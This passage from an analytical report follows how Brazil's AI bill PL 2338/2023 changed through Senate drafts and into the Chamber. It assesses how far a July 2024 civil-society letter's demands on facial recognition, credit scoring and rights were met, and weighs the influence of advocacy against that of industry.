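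At the September hearing, Nunes, who coordinates the security research centre CESeC, counted 442 facial recognition projects in Brazil, with 87 million people potentially under surveillance. He preferred a general ban. His alternative, which resembled the moratorium in demand 3, was to allow the technology only after a specific law is passed, and subject to the duties of high-risk systems. He quoted an exception for "serious crime" and called the term vague, but it does not appear in the clause the Senate passed, which sets its own thresholds. He was right that the clause does not require a specific law.

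The rapporteur, Ribeiro, wanted to loosen the restrictions instead. On the 26th of the month, apparently November 2025, he called the Senate text "too restrictive", according to the coalition and the Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira campaign. He argued that facial recognition could not be restricted because doing so would affect essential sectors such as public security. The technology has been useful to the authorities, who used it to identify people who stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023, according to Biometric Update. If police worked from recordings, though, a ban on live identification would not have prevented that use.

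In the joint statement that Transparência Brasil published on 18 December 2025, the two groups responded that the Senate's exceptions already cover every current use of facial recognition in policing and criminal prosecution. If so, it is hard to see what Ribeiro finds too restrictive, unless he wants to allow uses that police have not yet adopted.

Most of the statement's arguments are constitutional. The groups argue that checking a whole population against criminal databases imposes a "penalty of suspicion" on people who have done nothing, and that higher error rates for black people and women violate equality before the law. They add that the data protection law calls for a specific law on public security, which Congress has never passed. They also object to how states buy the technology. In Goiás, newly opened companies without relevant expertise won contracts worth millions, usually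 without competitive bidding.

Given these arguments, their request is surprisingly mild. They ask Ribeiro to reconsider and to add "control mechanisms and limitations" to the bill, but they don't repeat the call for a full ban. This may be tactical, since by then the more immediate danger was that deputies would weaken the text further.

Meanwhile, deputies moved ahead with a separate bill on facial recognition, PL 1828/2023. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026), the version ready for a vote in July 2026 would allow facial recognition cameras in streets, public buildings, and train, metro and bus stations. It would require transparency, data security and respect for fundamental rights, and would prohibit mass surveillance. Operators would need a formal request from a relative or an authority to search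 for a missing person, and the search would have a time limit.

The bill has since moved from the Chamber to the Senate. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026) records that it arrived on 1 September 2026 and was waiting for referral. The moratorium in demand 3 was meant to last until there was a federal law of this kind. The bill could become that law, but it would satisfy the signatories only if its safeguards matched those for high-risk systems. Its effect at the carnival would depend largely on whether scanning every face in the crowd counts as mass surveillance.

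## The July 2024 letter and how the bill changed

The bans on facial recognition and crime prediction were two of the seven changes sought in the July 2024 letter. Coalizão Direitos na Rede published it on 5 July, the day after Gomes presented a new draft and four days before the CTIA was due to vote. Access Now posted it on its site on 8 July as a joint appeal with the coalition.

The signatories supported passing PL 2338/2023, first in the committee and then in the full Senate, provided that senators made the seven changes. They approved of much of the July draft, including its rights for people affected by AI, algorithmic impact assessments and measures against racial discrimination. They also welcomed several additions to the 2023 text, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, rules for generative AI and the naming of the ANPD to coordinate oversight.

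They also welcomed changes to the rules on liability for harm. In the 2023 text, liability without fault depended on a system's risk class. The July draft applied the Consumer Protection Code, which does not require proof of fault, when the victim was a consumer, and the Civil Code in other cases. It also shifted the burden of proof when the victim lacked the knowledge or resources to prove a claim, or when the system made proof too difficult. This answered part of the coalition's 2023 criticism, but non-consumers harmed by high-risk systems could no longer rely on the bill's own rule of liability without fault.

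The published list of signatories has 63 organisations and 82 individuals. Besides Access Now and other digital-rights groups, it includes the Brazilian Press Association, the landless workers' movement MST, screenwriters, dubbing artists and the Workers' Party leadership in the Chamber. Others could join through an online form, so some may have signed after 5 July.

### The other five demands

Demands 1 and 2 asked for two conditions to be removed from the bans on AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The draft prohibited only systems "with the purpose of" doing these things, and only where they caused harm or were likely to. A betting app, for example, might learn which users gamble compulsively and send them offers late at night. Its owner could say the purpose was to increase revenue, and a regulator would also have to show that the offers caused harm or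 probably would. Access Now had already asked the EU to delete a similar harm condition from its AI Act.

In demand 4, they asked senators to put credit scoring back on the high-risk list, with a possible exception for fraud detection. They argued that people often need credit to get housing or health care, that research had found discrimination in scoring, including in Brazil, and that the EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk.

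In demand 6, the signatories asked for an "effective and meaningful" role for civil society in CRIA, the council in which regulators would cooperate, but did not say how many seats or what powers this would require. In demand 7, they asked for Articles 6, 8 and 17 of the 18 June draft to be restored, because Gomes had weakened transparency duties and the rights of affected people in the 4 July draft. They blamed this on lobbying by technology companies and industry.

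### Industry's objections

Business representatives argued at the committee's hearings that regulation would hold back innovation and cost start-ups and small companies too much, according to the letter's signatories, who opposed them. The Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the federal government, similarly warned that excessive or premature rules could harm technological development, and recommended flexible regulation that could change with the technology. Gomes cites this warning in his June report, which is reprinted in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024), the agenda for one of the hearings.

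The signatories replied that Brazil's consumer code and data protection law had not prevented innovation, and that the bill already gave smaller companies lighter duties. The second point is the more useful answer to the worry about cost, though they did not estimate what the lighter duties would cost a small firm. They answered the objection that AI was too new to regulate by saying that researchers had studied it for eight decades and that developers could always choose not to release a system.

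They were most suspicious of calls for more debate. Although civil society had also asked for a more inclusive process, they thought opponents were using the same request to delay the bill while risky systems spread. They also objected to posts on X that called the bill the "Bill of censorship". Some critics had compared the preliminary assessment, in which a company determines its system's risk class, to prior censorship of developers.

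According to the signatories, technology companies organised private events and foreign trips for the senators most involved in the bill. They name no company, senator or trip, so this is hard to check. The Senate's page on Pacheco's bill supports their complaint about a rush of late amendments, showing that senators filed 93 between 11 and 18 June. Not all of these helped industry. Under the draft, only public bodies had to stop using high-risk systems whose risks they could not eliminate or substantially reduce. Senator Alessandro Vieira proposed extending this duty to companies, but Gomes rejected the idea.

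The record also supports some of their criticism of the hearings, which the committee approved on 18 June at the request of Marcos Pontes, the senator behind the weaker rival text. The speakers on risk classification on 1 July came mainly from business, including the software association ABES and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and none represented a digital-rights group. The next day's hearing was more balanced, with speakers from the coalition (Paula Guedes), Transparência Brasil, Reporters Without Borders and the trade union federation CUT. On 3 July, Google and the banking federation Febraban appeared alongside the musicians Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat. Access Now did not speak at any of the three hearings.

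### The drafts up to July 2024

Gomes followed his preliminary text of 24 April with his first formal report and substitute text on 7 June. The substitute must have restored the list of high-risk uses missing from the April text, since a senator proposed deleting that list ten days later. It also included CRIA and a section on workers, both of which senators sought to amend on 11 June.

Gomes's 18 June version described the oversight system, called SIA, in detail. Existing regulators would supervise AI in their own fields, so the Central Bank would oversee banks' systems and the health regulator Anvisa medical ones. The ANPD would coordinate them and cover economic activities that have no regulator. CRIA would bring the regulators together, and a separate committee of scientists and other experts would give technical guidance. Gomes cited British and American policy as models. Businesses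 also wanted to avoid concentrating power in a new agency, according to Zanatta and Rielli.

Gomes told the committee that he had rewritten almost all the high-risk categories so that they would not cover whole sectors. He accepted a requirement for public participation in algorithmic impact assessments, which the earlier wording had required only "whenever possible". He exempted companies that only distribute a system from preparing an assessment. He rejected a proposal to apply the whole law only to high-risk systems.

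The committee's chair, Senator Carlos Viana, had proposed removing credit scoring from the list in December 2023. Gomes at first refused, saying that credit scoring "undeniably" had significant consequences for the people assessed, but he removed it 16 days later, in the draft of 4 July. The banking federation Febraban had spoken at a hearing the day before, but there is no direct evidence that the banks caused the change.

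The committee postponed its vote on 9 July, the same day Senator Marcos Rogério filed requests to delay both the debate and the vote. In September it held another hearing on self-regulation, with speakers from CNI, two Washington policy groups and the Rio research institute ITS, but none from the coalition. The bill did not change again until the end of November.

### The final drafts and the Senate vote

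On 28 November, Gomes presented a version with weaker duties for high-risk systems. He also removed rules on mass layoffs and the right of workers to take part in impact assessments. Zanatta and Rielli say he did this in response to requests from CNI. The remaining provisions on workers mostly required regulators and the labour ministry to write guidelines on training, workplace safety, collective bargaining and the risk of job losses.

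Marcos Rogério wanted to delete the rest of the worker protections and the copyright rules. Gomes refused, and the copyright rules stayed in the draft of 3 December. They require a company to publish a summary of the protected works it used to develop its system and to pay the copyright holders. Authors can object to the use of their work and negotiate payment collectively. Non-commercial research by scientific institutions, libraries and museums is exempt if they obtained the works lawfully and use only what they need.

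Artists had campaigned for these rules, and Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso and the actor Fernanda Torres were among those who signed a letter to senators. The coalition also warned publicly against attempts to remove them and published a paper on threats to rights in the bill. It is unclear whether Access Now took part in that campaign or was still a member of the coalition.

The last major changes came just before the committee approved the bill on 5 December. Until then, the draft allowed regulators to classify a new type of system as high-risk if it endangered information integrity, which the bill defines as an environment in which people can get reliable and diverse information. Gomes removed this criterion, along with the criteria covering risks to freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism. He said this was necessary to guarantee freedom of expression. A new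 Article 77 also requires a separate law for any rules on online content that may affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to recommend or moderate posts.

He also deleted the requirement that generative AI developers identify and reduce foreseeable risks before selling a system. This was a serious loss for the signatories, who in July had praised the draft's special rules for generative AI. He kept the requirement to label AI-generated content.

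According to the official record, Gomes changed his position on only one amendment between 3 and 5 December, accepting No. 157, by Marcos Rogério. That amendment may have been the source of some of these changes, but the record gives only its number.

Five days later the full Senate passed the bill, with four senators voting against it. Senators had filed 45 more amendments, but they withdrew 14 and rejected the rest. Gomes made a small change to the wording of Article 44.

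### Results of the five demands

The full Senate made no other changes to the committee's text, so Zanatta and Rielli's detailed analysis of that text is also a good guide to what the Senate passed.

| Demand | Text passed by the Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove "with the purpose of" from the bans | The phrase remains | Not met |
| 2. Remove the harm condition | The bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities still depend on harm | Not met |
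| 4. Return credit scoring to the high-risk list | Credit scoring is absent, but regulators can add new uses | Not met |
| 6. Give civil society an effective role | CRIA must cooperate with civil society, but the extent of its influence is uncertain | Partly met |
| 7. Restore Articles 6, 8 and 17 of the 18 June draft | Rights to an explanation, a challenge and human review cover only high-risk systems | Probably not met |

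The result for demand 7 is the least certain. The final text still allows companies to limit explanations to protect trade secrets, and makes the rights depend on the "state of the art" in technology. Gomes's November draft also moved away from strict duties, so he probably did not restore what he had cut in July.

Zanatta and Rielli believe the bill would prohibit chatbots like the one a 14-year-old in the United States used compulsively before dying. But the phrase at issue in Demand 1, which senators kept, would give the company behind such a chatbot a defence.

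The failure of demand 4 would affect people refused loans because of automated credit scores. Their rights to an explanation, to challenge the decision and to human review now depend on the system being high-risk, and credit scoring is no longer on the high-risk list. They might argue that credit is an essential private service, which is a high-risk category, but Gomes's deliberate removal of credit scoring would count against them. They would still have their rights under the data protection law.

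### Evidence that advocacy changed the bill

There is little evidence that the July letter changed the text. None of these five demands was fully met, and senators kept the facial recognition exceptions and the policing uses that the signatories wanted to ban. Only the demand on civil society's role was partly met, and those changes began before the letter. On 18 June, Gomes had accepted Vieira's amendment requiring CRIA to stay in contact with civil society. He had also added a chamber for different sectors within CRIA, partly in response to Pontes's proposal for a national council. The coalition may have suggested or lobbied for Vieira's amendment, but Gomes's report discusses amendments by number and does not identify who was behind them.

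The coalition more plausibly helped protect the bill's basic structure. The rights, governance rules and impact assessments that Pontes wanted to remove all survived in some form, as did the prohibited and high-risk categories. The coalition had defended this structure since 2023, but so had Data Privacy Brasil and the jurists who drafted it, and Pacheco also backed the bill. It is impossible to tell how much difference the coalition made, let alone how much Access Now contributed as one of the 63 organisations that signed the letter.

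When Gomes presented his final report to the committee, he cited the coalition's support along with that of the São Paulo industry federation FIESP, the health-sector confederation CNSaúde and Febraban. The coalition was an important enough ally to name, but its conditions had lost much of their force, because Gomes could cite its support without having made most of the changes it had asked for.

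Industry's influence is easier to document, at least on workers' rights, where Zanatta and Rielli connect a particular deletion to requests from CNI. Their organisation had signed the July letter and was campaigning for the bill, so they were not neutral, but they were critical of the deletion and had no obvious reason to exaggerate CNI's success. No comparable account links a change in the text to Access Now.

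### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. On 10 December 2025, Coalizão Direitos na Rede wrote to deputies asking Ribeiro to publish his report and give civil society time to study any changes to the Senate text. The 2024 signatories had criticised opponents for demanding more debate, but this time the coalition had not yet seen his report. Transparência Brasil's notice attributes the letter to the coalition alone. Access Now had left the coalition by then, and there is no sign that it signed separately.

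Motta postponed the vote in June 2026, and in July the Chamber put it off until after the October elections. Startupi reported that companies meanwhile had to adapt to strict rules from the electoral court without a general AI law. The delay has also left room for narrower proposals. Senado Notícias mentions PL 846/2026, on public-sector AI governance, and PL 750/2026, which would provide for AI monitoring of men who have attacked women.

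Ribeiro's relations with technology companies have also become an issue. Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, reported that Ribeiro had visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip and supported looser duties for AI companies. He was also rapporteur of a bill on tax breaks for data centres, which the government originally expected to cost R$7.2 billion between 2026 and 2028. The director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil accused him of gutting AI regulation. His support for looser duties suggests that the Chamber may weaken the Senate text further, though the visits do not prove that companies shaped his report.

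By early December 2026, still no vote had been reported. On 2 December, Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess, due to begin on 23 December. According to *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026), the 2027 budget is a main priority, and deputies have fast-tracked 16 bills, including one on taxing data-centre services. If deputies do not vote on PL 2338/2023 before the recess, the decision will probably fall to the new Chamber that takes office on 1 February 2027.
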